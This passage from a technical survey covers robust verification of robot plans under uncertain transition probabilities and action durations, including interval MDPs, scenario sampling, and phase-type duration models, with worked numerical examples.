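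An adaptation of one of their examples shows why it matters whether the lower bound on a probability is zero. A robot in room p can finish its task there with probability 0.3, or try to move to room q, where it would finish with probability 0.9. If the move fails, the robot stays in p and can try again. If each move works with probability at least 0.01, the robot eventually reaches q under every model in the set, and the robust value is 0.9. If the lower bound is 0, the set includes a model in which the move never works, and the robust value is 0.3.

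Replacing the 0 with a tiny positive number would raise the guarantee from 0.3 to 0.9 without any new evidence. To justify the change, the data would have to rule out the model in which the door to q is permanently locked, and a single successful move through the door would be enough.

### Independent and shared probabilities

The hand calculation treats each action separately. That is correct only if nature's choice for one action places no restriction on its choice for another, a property called rectangularity. Suilen and colleagues illustrate it with a small model that has three unknown probabilities. In state s₀, action a leads to s₁ with probability x, and action b leads there with probability y. In state s₂, the only action leads back to s₀ with probability z. They compare three uncertainty sets:

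- x, y and z can each take any value from 0.1 to 0.9. The set is (s, a)-rectangular, meaning that every state-action pair is independent of the others.
- x lies between 0.1 and 0.4, y must equal 2x, and z is free between 0.1 and 0.9. Actions in the same state now depend on each other but different states do not, so the set is s-rectangular.
- x lies between 0.1 and 0.4, y equals 2x, and z equals x. The dependence crosses states, so the set is non-rectangular.

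Real systems often have dependencies of the last kind. Wind affects a drone in every part of a valley, and the same crowd slows a robot in several corridors. Suppose a drone needs a gust in one cell and calm air in the next, and the probability of a gust, p, is the same in both but known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The drone succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which falls to 0.09 at either end of the range. A rectangular model allows the gust probability to differ between cells. Its worst case is 0.1 in the first cell and 0.9 in the second, which gives a success probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The best case rises from 0.25 with a shared p to 0.81 in the rectangular model.

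The value of 0.01 is still a valid lower bound, because the rectangular set contains every model with a shared p as well as many that can't occur. Engineers can therefore always enlarge a complicated set to a rectangular one, though the guarantee may be lower. For some tasks it stays the same. If three doors share one unknown probability of being open, the worst case for all of them is the lower end of the interval, whether or not the model treats their probabilities as linked. The guarantee falls when a high value of the parameter helps in one place and hurts in another.

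Randomising can help when the outcome probabilities of different actions in the same state depend on each other. One of Suilen and colleagues' examples reduces to a choice between two actions, each with a reward of 50 or 100. Action a gives 50 with probability x and action b gives 100 with probability x, where x is unknown but lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If x can depend on the chosen action, the worst-case expected reward is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. If it can't, the planner can toss a fair coin between a and b and get an expected reward of 75 whatever x is. A crowd that doesn't react to the robot's choice is closer to the second case, so a fully rectangular model would be too pessimistic about it.

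### Probabilities that change during the run

Formulations also differ in whether nature can change the probabilities over time. Under static uncertainty, nature must use the same probabilities each time the robot returns to a state and repeats an action, while under dynamic uncertainty it can choose new ones each time.

Suilen and colleagues credit Iyengar with proving that the two give the same robust value in (s, a)-rectangular models, provided that the planner and nature base their choices only on the current state. In the doorway example, the worst probabilities for one try are also the worst for the next, so nature gains nothing by being allowed to change them. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for total and long-run average rewards, in which nature may also base its choices on the history of the run.

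The robot therefore still gets through with probability at least 0.83 if the doorway's probabilities drift from second to second but stay inside their intervals. The same reasoning covers dependencies between doors, as long as the chance that the next door is open stays inside its interval whatever the robot has already found. During an all-staff meeting, that chance may be close to 0, far outside any interval fitted to ordinary days.

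### Which sets are tractable

How hard the computation is depends on rectangularity and on whether the set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed transition functions is also allowed. Suilen and colleagues summarise results by Wiesemann and co-authors for discounted rewards and static uncertainty:

| Uncertainty set | Kind of policy that suffices | Computing a policy's worst-case value |
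|---|---|---|
| Convex, (s, a)-rectangular | Deterministic, current state only | Polynomial time |
| Convex, s-rectangular | Randomised, current state only | Polynomial time |
| Convex, non-rectangular | Randomised, uses history | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, (s, a)-rectangular | Deterministic, current state only | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, s-rectangular | Randomised, uses history | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, non-rectangular | Randomised, uses history | NP-hard |

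NP-hard problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Interval MDPs are in the easiest row, which largely explains their popularity.

History helps in non-rectangular models because past outcomes are evidence about probabilities elsewhere. In a multi-environment MDP, for example, the set of possible models is a finite list of complete transition functions, perhaps one for ordinary days and one for meeting days. A robot that finds the first two doors closed has evidence that it is a meeting day and can change its plan for the third. Computing such plans is hard. With an arbitrary number of environments, even deciding whether one policy reaches a goal with probability 1 in all of them is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

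### Sampling whole environments

Worst-case planning can also be too strict in principle. A drone that could deliver its payload in most weather fails a worst-case test if the set of models includes one rare storm. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) therefore ask how often the drone will face an environment in which it can meet its requirement. They write transition probabilities as formulas over shared parameters such as wind strength, so their method can handle dependencies between states without difficulty.

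The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N sets of parameter values independently from the distribution of environments, for instance from historical weather records.
2. Insert each into the model, which gives N ordinary MDPs.
3. Solve each MDP with a standard model checker and count the number k that fail the requirement.
4. Compute a lower bound t on the probability that a new environment will meet the requirement.

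For a chosen confidence β, the bound is the solution of

(1 − β)/N = Σ C(N, i) · (1 − t)ⁱ · tᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

The right-hand side is the probability of at most k failures in N draws if the true success rate is t. With 100 samples and 20 failures, t is 0.654 at 90 percent confidence. This is a PAC guarantee, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states or parameters, because each sampled environment is counted only as a success or a failure.

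The bound is looser than necessary. If the requirement is fixed in advance, k follows a binomial distribution, and a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound applies directly. This replaces (1 − β)/N on the left with 1 − β and gives about 0.74 in the same example. With several thousand samples, the difference shrinks to around one percentage point.

Engineers can also choose the success threshold after seeing the results. If they use the lowest success probability among the N sampled environments, then with confidence β, a new environment will do at least as well with probability at least (1 − β)^(1/N). For 1,000 samples and 99 percent confidence, this bound is 0.995, because if more than 0.5 percent of environments were worse than the threshold, 1,000 samples would very probably have included one.

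Badings and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with 900 weather parameters and around 10,000 states. The drone had to reach the target safely with probability at least 0.9. Sampling and solving 5,000 environments took 9.5 minutes. (The paper gives 1,000 samples in one place, but the width of the bounds fits 5,000.) With every weather condition equally likely, the drone could meet the requirement on at least 90.6 percent of days, at 99.99 percent confidence.

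That result involves three probabilities. The drone succeeds with probability at least 0.9 on a suitable day, and at least 90.6 percent of days are suitable. The 99.99 percent confidence is the probability that the random sample gives a valid bound on the share of suitable days. If that bound holds, the drone completes at least 0.9 × 0.906 ≈ 82 percent of its missions overall.

The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the day's parameters before take-off and chooses a policy for them, because the method allows a different policy in each environment. An operator who can't observe the weather needs one policy for all days. The same sampling procedure can check such a policy once it is fixed, since the policy turns each sampled MDP into a Markov chain.

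On nine standard benchmark instances, 25,000 samples gave lower and upper bounds 2 to 4 percentage points apart at 99.99 percent confidence. Solving 1,000 samples took less than two seconds for six of the instances and 157 seconds for the slowest, a model of a fault-tolerant circuit with 866,000 states. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier version of the method. The later paper corrects a technical error in the earlier statistical proof, which makes one of the bounds slightly lower.

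The guarantee depends on future environments coming from the same distribution as the samples. In the drone experiment, when wind to the north was twice as likely as wind in other directions, the share of suitable days was between 77.0 and 83.2 percent, with 99.99 percent confidence in each bound. An operator who had sampled from the uniform distribution and then flown in a valley with this wind would have falsely claimed that at least 90.6 percent of days were suitable. All the distributions in these tests were artificial, so the results do not show how well historical weather records would predict next year's flights. Consecutive days also tend to have similar weather, which breaks the assumption of independent draws.

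### Solvers with proven error bounds

Robust value iteration has the same stopping problem as ordinary value iteration, and so does PRISM's solver for interval MDPs. Meggendorfer and colleagues provide a sound alternative that keeps a lower and an upper bound, as interval iteration does for ordinary MDPs.

An existing game solver can handle the game between planner and nature if it is written out in full, but nature then needs one move for each corner of the uncertainty set, which can be a huge number. If an action has 20 outcomes and each probability can deviate equally far up or down, the set has 184,756 corners. The sorting step from the hand calculation finds the worst corner without listing the others. Meggendorfer and colleagues use such shortcuts throughout and never write out the game. Under the constant-support assumption, they can also merge end components as in an ordinary MDP,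 because nature can't block any of the exits.

Without that assumption, nature may be able to trap the robot in one part of a component, as it did in room p. For intervals that begin at zero, their algorithm identifies likely traps from the current bounds and lowers the upper bounds there to the value of the best exit. This works when the goal is to maximise total reward or reach a target at the lowest cost. For some other objectives, a sound answer may still require solving the full game.

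They compared their program with PRISM on four models with interval probabilities, asking for bounds within 10⁻⁶ of each other:

| Model | States | Sound solver | PRISM, no error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

The two tools agreed on the values, so PRISM's stopping rule did no visible harm here. At worst, the error bound roughly doubled the run time. The largest model, a network protocol with 1.46 million states, took 32 seconds, less than any of the four in the table, so a model's structure affects run time more than its size does. On a 15 × 15 grid, an earlier tool that builds the whole game took 136 seconds, while the new solver took less than one. On 100 × 100 grids, the earlier tool failed to finish within 15 minutes, and the new solver took 6 to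 12 seconds.

### Several decision-makers

Some uncertainty comes from other agents that make their own choices, such as other aircraft near a drone. Concurrent stochastic games model this with players who choose their actions simultaneously. Ordinary versions assume exact transition probabilities, but *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaces them with intervals.

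When two players have directly opposed goals, the solver can assume that the uncertain transition probabilities take the values that most help the opponent. For each combination of actions, it finds the worst distribution as before, then uses linear programming to find each player's best randomised choice. This could guarantee that the drone reaches its target with at least a given probability, whatever the other aircraft do and whichever transition probabilities in the intervals are correct.

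Games in which both players have their own goals are harder. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. A robust equilibrium must be an equilibrium for every transition function in the set, and it may not exist even if each individual game has an equilibrium. He and Parker add nature as a third player that minimises the other two players' combined reward, compute the equilibria of this game, and discard those that are not robust. They test robustness by solving an interval MDP to find the most that a player could gain by deviating under the most favourable probabilities.

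They added the method to PRISM-games and tested it on large benchmarks. For opposed goals, they report performance comparable to that for ordinary concurrent games.

### Are robust values too pessimistic to use?

Critics often complain that robust planning gives guarantees too low to act on. Suppose a robot has a longer task, with 20 drives along 20 different edges, and has already driven each edge 1,000 times with 10 failures per edge. The estimated probability of completing the task is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. At 95 percent joint confidence, each edge's true success probability could be as low as about 0.976, so the robust value is 0.976²⁰ ≈ 0.62.

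As with the three doors, this assumes the worst for every edge at once. If the errors are independent, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.84 for the whole task. The complaint is therefore justified here, since the robot will almost certainly do much better than 0.62.

The simplest remedy is more data. With 10,000 drives per edge and the same failure rate, the robust value rises to about 0.76. Parameter sharing can raise it further using only the existing data. If all 20 edges have the same failure probability, the engineer can pool the 20,000 existing drives, and the robust value becomes 0.79. But this replaces a statistical assumption with one about the building. If one edge runs past the kitchen and fails far more often than the rest, the pooled figure is wrong for every task that relies heavily on that edge.

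Changing the shape of the set sometimes makes the worst case less pessimistic. For the drive from v3 to v4, the intervals gave a worst case of 0.64. A set containing all distributions within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from the estimate gives about 0.67, because it excludes distributions in which several probabilities are extreme at once. Meggendorfer and colleagues' solver can handle such sets, which earlier tools could not. The engineer still needs a statistical reason to believe that the true distribution lies in the smaller set, and shrinking the set because the answer was disappointing would void the guarantee.

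Engineers can avoid planning for the coincidence of 20 simultaneous errors by sampling whole models from a distribution that represents their beliefs. The result then depends on those beliefs and allows failure in a small share of models.

Pessimism does less damage when the operator has a threshold to meet. If the robust value is above the threshold, the policy passes, even though the true value is probably higher. If the best-case value, maximised over both policies and models, is below the threshold, no policy can meet the requirement under any model in the set. Otherwise, there is not yet enough data to decide. In the example with 20 drives, the policy meets a requirement of 0.6, but deciding whether a requirement of 0.75 can be met takes more data or a justified way of pooling the existing data.

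It is an open question how pessimistic the robust values are on real robots. Meggendorfer and colleagues made their larger test models by adding intervals or balls of a chosen size to standard benchmarks. Their experiments measure speed, and the benchmarks don't correspond to real systems whose performance could be compared with the robust value.

### What no set of probabilities covers

Every transition function in an uncertainty set uses the same list of states. If the office map has no state for a robot trapped in a lift, every model in the set gives that event probability zero, however wide the intervals are. The models also give probability zero to any unlisted transition between existing states, such as a drive to v4 that ends at v7.

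Planning against a set of transition functions also doesn't protect against wrong labels. Suppose the fire exit is at v2 but someone marked v0 by mistake. The robust policy will avoid v0 with a guaranteed probability, even under the worst transition function in the set, but it may still park in front of the exit.

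## Errors in the model of how long actions take

A robot can succeed as often as predicted and still finish too late. The office planner of Lacerda and colleagues gives each action a single expected time. The model therefore yields the average length of an outing, 17.27 seconds in the three-door example, but almost no information about the chance that an outing takes longer than 30 seconds. An operator with a deadline needs to know that chance, which depends on how much action durations vary around their means and whether they vary together.

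### Means, exponential delays and general distributions

The simplest duration model assigns each action a mean duration, and adding these means along a run gives the expected total. The sum is correct whatever the shapes of the distributions, and even if the durations depend on one another, provided each mean is correct for its state and action.

A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) gives each transition a rate. If the rates out of a state add up to λ, the time spent there follows an exponential distribution, with mean 1/λ and probability e^(−λt) of exceeding t. Because the model includes time, a model checker can compute the probability of meeting a deadline. The survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues includes the example property that a server response takes more than one second with probability at most 0.02. But the exponential distribution is memoryless, so an action that has already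 run for a minute has the same expected remaining time as one that has just begun, which is true of few robot actions.

Semi-Markov models allow any distribution for the time spent in a state. Engineers often approximate this distribution with a phase-type distribution, which is the distribution of the time a small CTMC takes to reach a final state, so that existing CTMC tools can do the analysis. The accuracy of the resulting deadline probabilities depends on how closely the phase-type distribution fits the original.

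### Ten actions and a deadline

Suppose a mission consists of ten actions in a row, each with a mean of 10 seconds, and has to finish within 150 seconds. The expected total is 100 seconds in every row of this table:

| How the durations vary | Probability of missing the deadline |
|---|---|
| Each action takes exactly 10 s | 0 |
| Independent exponential durations | 0.070 |
| One exponential slowdown shared by all ten actions | 0.223 |
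| Unknown, apart from the mean | at most 0.667 |

With independent exponential durations, the mission is late if fewer than ten actions finish in 150 seconds. The number that would finish in that time has a Poisson distribution with mean 15, so the probability is

Σ e⁻¹⁵ · 15ⁱ / i!, summed over i from 0 to 9

In the row with the shared slowdown, a crowd multiplies the duration of every action in the mission by the same random factor. The total time is ten times a single exponential duration, so it exceeds 150 seconds with probability e^(−1.5).

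The last row is Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches t with probability at most m/t. The mean alone gives no tighter bound, because a mission that takes 150 seconds with probability 2/3, and almost no time otherwise, also has an expected total of 100 seconds.

In both exponential cases, the log of any one action has the same mean and histogram. An engineer who fits each action perfectly and then assumes independence would report a 0.07 probability of missing the deadline when the true probability could be 0.22. The ratio between the two probabilities grows as the deadline gets longer. At 300 seconds, the probability of a miss is about seven in a million with independent durations and 5 percent with a shared slowdown.

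Knowing the variance helps if it is small. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that a quantity with variance σ² exceeds its mean by a or more is at most σ²/(σ² + a²), whatever the shape of its distribution. If each action has a standard deviation of 3 seconds and the durations are uncorrelated, the total has a variance of 90, and the mission is late with probability at most 90/(90 + 2,500), or 3.5 percent. For the shared slowdown, the variance is 10,000 and the bound is 80 percent, which is worse than Markov's.

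Hard limits on each action's duration bound the total time whether or not the durations are independent. Probabilistic timed automata, which add clocks to an MDP, let the modeller state that an action takes between 7 and 13 seconds without giving probabilities. Ten such actions in sequence take at most 130 seconds. An engineer can enforce a limit with a timeout, but an action that exceeds it then counts as a failure. If ten actions have exponentially distributed durations with a mean of 10 seconds, and the robot aborts the mission when any action exceeds 15 seconds, no mission runs past 150 seconds, but with independent durations only 8 percent of missions finish all ten actions.

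### What the office planner's means hide

Lacerda and colleagues warn that the time an outing takes can have a very large variance, since an outing with closed doors is very different from one with open doors, so they report separate expected times for success and failure. Within each outing, though, they still treat each action as taking its mean time.

One of their own examples shows how this can go wrong. A robot searches for an object and gives up after a time limit. In the morning it finds the object with probability 0.3 and the expected search time is 55 seconds. In the late afternoon the probability is 0.6 and the expected time 33 seconds. If the limit and the average length of a successful search are the same on both occasions, the limit must be 77 seconds and a successful search must take about 3.7:

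0.7 × 77 + 0.3 × 3.7 = 55

0.4 × 77 + 0.6 × 3.7 = 33

An unsuccessful search takes 77 seconds and a successful one takes a few seconds on average, but the model assigns 55 seconds to the morning search whatever its outcome. The overall expected time is still correct, but the separate times for success and failure are wrong. For a task that consists of this search alone, the model overstates the time to success by about 51 seconds and understates the time to failure by 22. Giving each outcome its own state and duration would remove the error.

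Some newer methods compute the distribution of a quantity such as energy use, as well as its mean. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose flights use 7.51 units of energy on average, with a standard deviation of 4.91. The flights fall into two groups, and few use close to 7.51 units. From the mean and standard deviation alone, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at least half of the flights use less than 12.42 units.

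Their method works on a Markov chain, so an MDP needs a fixed policy first. It calculates the averages of the cost, its square, its cube and so on, which mathematicians call moments. Each moment is the solution of a system of linear equations. If state s costs r, and u₁ and u₂ are the first two moments of the cost still to come, then

u₂(s) = r² + 2r · Σ P(s, s′) · u₁(s′) + Σ P(s, s′) · u₂(s′)

An optimiser then searches for a mixture of simple distributions with nearly the same moments. It favours high-entropy mixtures, which add as little structure as possible beyond the moments. A checker can use the fitted distribution to determine whether requirements of the form "the cost stays below r* with probability at least α" hold.

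Computing the full distribution of total time cannot make up for a model that contains only mean durations. The model assigns each state a fixed time, so the distribution reflects differences between paths but not variation in how long each action takes. For a sequence of ten actions averaging 10 seconds each, the method would predict a total of exactly 100 seconds and no chance of missing any deadline later than that.

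### Exponential predictions against measured times

In *Accurate Analysis of Quality Properties of Software with Observation-Based Markov Chain Refinement*, Paterson and Calinescu (2017) measured how inaccurate exponential models can be. They built a travel application that calls six public web services, such as a rail arrivals board and a weather forecast, and ran 270 requests through it. They set the rate of each service to one over its mean response time, as is standard, and used PRISM to predict how many requests would finish within a given time. The probabilities of the different kinds of request were fixed in advance, so the durations were the main source of error.

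*Observation-Enhanced QoS Analysis of Component-Based Systems* (Paterson and Calinescu, 2020), the extended version of the study, gives the figures for a one-second limit. The model predicted that 41.5 percent of all requests would finish in time, but only 16.4 percent did. For requests about day trips, it predicted 36.3 percent, but none finished in time. The shortest observed times explain why. A day-trip request needs a location, a departures board, a weather forecast and a traffic report, and the fastest responses from these four services took 49, 45, 706 and 179 milliseconds. These add up to 979 milliseconds, so even a request that got the fastest observed response from every service would have finished only 21 milliseconds before the limit. An exponential distribution has no such minimum and gives very short times a substantial probability.

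At two seconds, the model erred in the other direction, putting the success rates at 79 and 74 percent when both were above 80. An engineer who required 80 percent would have rejected services that met the requirement. An exponential model can therefore either underestimate or overestimate the success rate. In this case it spread the response times too widely, which overstated the probability of both very fast and very slow requests.

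Paterson and Calinescu note that long-run properties, such as the fraction of time that a system spends in a given state, depend only on the mean time in each state. A CTMC's assumption that these times are exponentially distributed therefore causes no error in such properties.

### Replacing one delay with many stages

The simplest way to make a duration with mean m less variable is to divide it into k consecutive stages, each exponentially distributed with rate k/m. The total then has an Erlang distribution with mean m and variance m²/k. To match a measured mean and variance, an engineer chooses k close to the squared mean divided by the variance. For example, an action with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds needs 100/25 = 4 stages.

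The number of stages makes a great difference to the ten-action mission, again with independent durations:

| Stages per action | Standard deviation of one action | Probability of missing 150 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 0.070 |
| 2 | 7.1 s | 0.022 |
| 4 | 5 s | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 3.2 s | 0.000006 |

Each added stage adds states to the model, and approximating a fixed delay with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the delay takes 10,000 stages. An Erlang distribution can't have a standard deviation above its mean. To fit durations that vary more than that, the chain needs branches, so that an action enters a fast sequence of stages with one probability and a slow sequence with another.

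Paterson and Calinescu's method, OMNI, takes the shortest observed duration as a fixed delay and approximates it by an Erlang distribution. The user sets how often the approximation may finish too early. A 0.05 probability of finishing more than 10 percent early requires 259 Erlang stages. OMNI then sorts the remaining times into clusters and fits one branch of a phase-type distribution to each.

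They measured the error as the area between the predicted and the actual curve over all time limits up to four seconds:

| Model | States | Error, all requests | Error, day trips | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7 | 0.325 | 0.402 | under 0.1 s |
| 10 stages per minimum time | 67 | 0.113 | 0.150 | under 0.1 s |
| 259 stages per minimum time | 1,561 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 1.1 s |
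| 10 stages, coarse fit of the rest | 122 | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.2 s |
| 259 stages, finer fit of the rest | 1,766 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 5.2 s |

Averaged over the four seconds, the gap between the curves fell from 8 percentage points to less than 1 for all requests. The error in a third property, the expected profit under a pricing scheme that penalises slow responses, fell from 0.377 to 0.063. The refinement that needed the least computation removed about two thirds of the error in the success rates, so a team with little computing power gains most from modelling the minimum times at all.

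The improvement also held on data not used in the fit. In three further four-hour runs over two days, errors fell by 77 to 90 percent. With only a fifth of the original observations, the average error for all requests was 0.074. The 2020 study added an IT support system at a Brazilian institute with more than 44,000 users. The team took both the durations and the transition probabilities for this system from real logs, and errors fell by 94.7 to 97 percent. The method's developers did all this testing, and two days is too short to show how quickly a fitted model goes out of date.

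OMNI assumes that the components' durations are independent, and Paterson and Calinescu state that it does not apply otherwise, for instance when components share a server. They measured the correlation between each pair of services and interpreted the values, which ranged from −0.17 to 0.11, as a lack of correlation. With samples of this size, values in that range could well be due to chance. But small correlations affect long missions more than they affect a web request that calls four or five services. If every pair of the ten actions had a correlation of 0.11, the variance of the total duration would be about twice what it would be if the durations were independent (1 + 9 × 0.11 ≈ 2).

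The number of states grows in proportion to the number of components as long as they run one after another, and Paterson and Calinescu confirmed this for systems of up to 96 components. Timers that run simultaneously require many more states, because the model needs one for every combination of stages. Two such timers with 259 stages each have 67,081 combinations. The 2020 version refines only what matters for the property being checked. It leaves out components that cannot affect the result. It also needs no stages for the minimum time of a component that runs exactly once on every relevant path, since that time shifts the whole distribution by a constant. These changes cut verification times by more than half.

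### A good fit with a wrong tail

A model can match the mean and variance of an action's duration and still give long delays the wrong probability. Suppose an action takes 9 seconds with probability 0.99 and 109 seconds with probability 0.01, perhaps because a trolley is blocking the corridor. Its mean is 10 seconds and its standard deviation is 9.95 seconds, so a single exponential stage matches both almost exactly. With ten independent actions of this kind, one long delay makes the total 190 seconds, and the probability of at least one long delay is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096.

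| Deadline | Fitted exponential model | True probability of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 150 s | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| 180 s | 0.015 | 0.096 |

Under the fitted model, 30 more seconds would remove most of the risk, but in fact they would change nothing. Matching more moments, as Ji and colleagues do, would reveal the mismatch, because the third moment is much larger than an exponential distribution allows. However, this works only if the data contain the long delays, and a log of 100 actions has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

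Any phase-type model can also be inaccurate for very long delays, because its tail eventually shrinks exponentially, however many stages it has. If real delays have a heavier tail, a model fitted to ordinary days will understate the risk of missing some sufficiently distant deadline, even if it fits every recorded duration well.

### Planning with stages

The duration model also affects which policy the planner chooses. For example, a robot might be able to abandon the action that usually lasts 9 seconds and sometimes 109, and switch to an alternative that always takes 18. In an exponential model with mean 10, the expected remaining time is always 10 seconds, so the planner never switches. But an action that hasn't finished after 9 seconds will actually take another 100. If the robot switches at that point, a mission exceeds 150 seconds only when at least four actions are delayed, which happens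 in about two missions in a million. If it never switches, about one mission in ten exceeds 150 seconds.

Even with the right distribution of action durations, a standard semi-Markov planner may miss a reason to switch actions partway through, because it makes decisions only when the state changes. Younes and Simmons (2004), in *Solving generalized semi-Markov decision processes using continuous phase-type distributions*, found that adding phases produces better policies than standard semi-Markov methods. A phase records roughly how far an action has progressed, so the policy can switch actions before the current one finishes. Their generalized models also let several events run at once, such as a battery draining while a robot drives, without restarting the timing of one whenever another occurs.

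To solve such a model, they replace each general distribution with a phase-type distribution and convert the result into an ordinary MDP by uniformization. Uniformization uses an imaginary clock that ticks at random moments, at a rate at least as high as the total exit rate of any state. If the clock ticks at rate 0.4 and a state has a total exit rate of 0.1, the system leaves that state at a given tick with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays. Standard solvers can handle the resulting discrete steps.

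The robot can't observe phases, since they exist only in the model. *Planning and Execution with Phase Transitions* therefore treats them as hidden features and calculates their probabilities from what the robot can observe. Suppose an action has two stages with a mean of 5 seconds each. If it is still running after 10 seconds, it is in its second stage with probability 2/3, and the expected remaining time is 6.7 seconds. The method combines these probabilities with the value of each action in each phase.

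A planner that solves the MDP as if phases were visible computes the value of a policy that no robot can execute. That value is an upper bound on what a real policy can achieve in the model, so reporting it as the probability of success would be optimistic. Simulating the policy that the robot will use, with durations drawn from the original distributions, gives a safer estimate.

When a task has a deadline, the best action can depend on how much time is left. Adding a clock with 150 one-second steps to the 16,672-state delivery model would produce about 2.5 million states. In *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources*, Marecki, Koenig and Tambe keep time continuous instead. They use phase-type distributions to approximate the distribution of each action's duration or battery use to any desired accuracy, then apply value iteration.

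*Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2017) reduces the computation needed to plan for robots by splitting planning into two steps. Its example is a delivery robot in a care home that also tries to entertain residents along the way. The planner first uses expected times to find the best trade-offs between finishing quickly and achieving such optional goals. It then uses these results to prune a model with more detailed timing. The final policy depends on the time and comes with a probability of completing the task within a time bound, which the 2019 planner does not provide.

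Pruning routes by expected time can discard a route that is slower on average but more likely to meet the deadline. Suppose a route has ten actions whose durations are independent and exponentially distributed, each with a mean of 9 seconds. It takes 90 seconds on average and misses the 150-second deadline with probability 0.03. A route that always takes 100 seconds never misses the deadline, but the planner would discard it because its expected time is longer.

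### Rates estimated from few observations

Even if a duration model has the right shape, its rates must be estimated from data. Suppose the ten actions are independent and exponential with a common mean, and the engineer has recorded 20 durations that average 10 seconds. The 95 percent interval for the mean is 6.7 to 16.4 seconds. Over that interval, the model's probability of missing the deadline ranges from 0.001 to 0.57. With 200 durations, the range is 0.024 to 0.17. The expected total duration is far less sensitive, with an interval of 67 to 164 seconds for 20 observations and 87 to 115 seconds for 200.

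The calculation is easy here because slower actions always increase the risk. In a CTMC with branches, a wrong rate can also change which state the system enters next. For example, a robot in a doorway might get through at a rate of 0.09 per second and get stuck at a rate of 0.01 per second. It then leaves the doorway state after 10 seconds on average and gets stuck with probability 0.01/0.10, or 10 percent. If the true rate of getting through is only 0.045 per second, the average time rises to 18 seconds and the probability of getting stuck rises to 18 percent. The error in the rate therefore affects both the duration and the success probability, which cannot happen in the office planner because durations and success probabilities are separate inputs there.

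When several rates are uncertain and related, engineers can sample them together as a set, as Badings and colleagues did with weather conditions for their drone. If one unknown factor, such as the floor surface, affects the speed of every drive, each sample should change all the drives together. Sampling each rate separately would let the errors cancel out and make the plan look more likely to meet its deadline than it is.

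### Imprecise timestamps

Recorded durations can be wrong before anyone fits a model to them. Suppose the software checks every five seconds after an action starts whether it has finished, and records the time of the first check that finds it finished. Exponential durations with a mean of 10 seconds then appear to have a mean of 12.7 seconds, and collecting more data only makes the engineer more confident in that figure. An exponential model with the longer mean gives the ten-action mission a 26 percent chance of missing its deadline, when the true chance is 7 percent.

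If the engineer knows only that each recorded duration is within two seconds of the true one, the average could also be off by up to two seconds, however long the log is. The model should include this uncertainty in addition to the statistical uncertainty. Timestamp errors matter less for whole missions timed by a single continuous clock. If the recorded end of each action is also the recorded start of the next, the errors in between cancel, and the total is wrong only by the errors in the first and last timestamps. If the robot has often completed a mission, the recorded totals are therefore better evidence of whether it will meet a deadline than a sum of separately fitted action durations. The totals also include any slowdown that affects several actions at once.

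### Timeouts and aborted runs

A log of a robot with timeouts contains no full durations for its slowest actions, only the fact that they lasted at least until the limit. Statisticians call such data censored. Suppose durations are exponential with a mean of 10 seconds and the software stops every action after 15. About 22 percent of actions reach the limit. The estimated mean depends on what the engineer does with them, and so does the predicted chance of missing 150 seconds once somebody removes the limit:

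| Treatment of stopped actions | Estimated mean | Predicted miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.7 s | 0.0001 |
| Count them as 15 s | 7.8 s | 0.007 |
| Total running time divided by completed actions | 10 s | 0.07 |

Leaving out actions that have no finish entry is the easiest mistake to make, because a script that calculates durations by matching start and finish entries does it automatically. This omission makes the predicted risk about 800 times too low.

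Counting a stopped action as 15 seconds is correct if the engineer wants to know how long an attempt lasts and the robot will keep the same timeout. The office planner's search times seem to measure attempts in this way, since they include searches that reach the limit. A mean calculated from such times is no longer valid once somebody changes the timeout, even if nothing in the building has changed.

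The last row of the table recovers the true mean only because the durations are exponential. The log contains no information about what happens after 15 seconds. It would be the same whether every stopped action needed one more second, which would make the mean 8 seconds, or another minute, which would make it about 21. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data, doesn't assume a distribution, but when every action has the same 15-second limit, it describes durations only up to that limit. To learn about longer durations, the team has to let some actions run past the limit, at least in tests.

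Runs that people abort are harder to correct for. The formula in the table assumes that stopping an action has nothing to do with how much longer it would have taken. A fixed timeout satisfies this assumption for exponential durations, but a technician who presses the stop button when the robot looks stuck violates it, because the stopped runs are the ones that would have lasted longest. Treating them like ordinary timeouts underestimates the mean duration. If the log records who stopped each run and why, the engineer can at least separate these cases and test how much the deadline guarantee changes under pessimistic assumptions about them.

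## Models with the wrong states, dependencies or labels

More data can correct a probability or duration only if the model includes it. The office robot's 0.729 also depends on the doors being independent, on each state including everything that affects the next step, and on labels such as "door open" matching what happens in the building. If any of these assumptions is wrong, collecting more data for the same model won't remove the error.

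### Doors that close together

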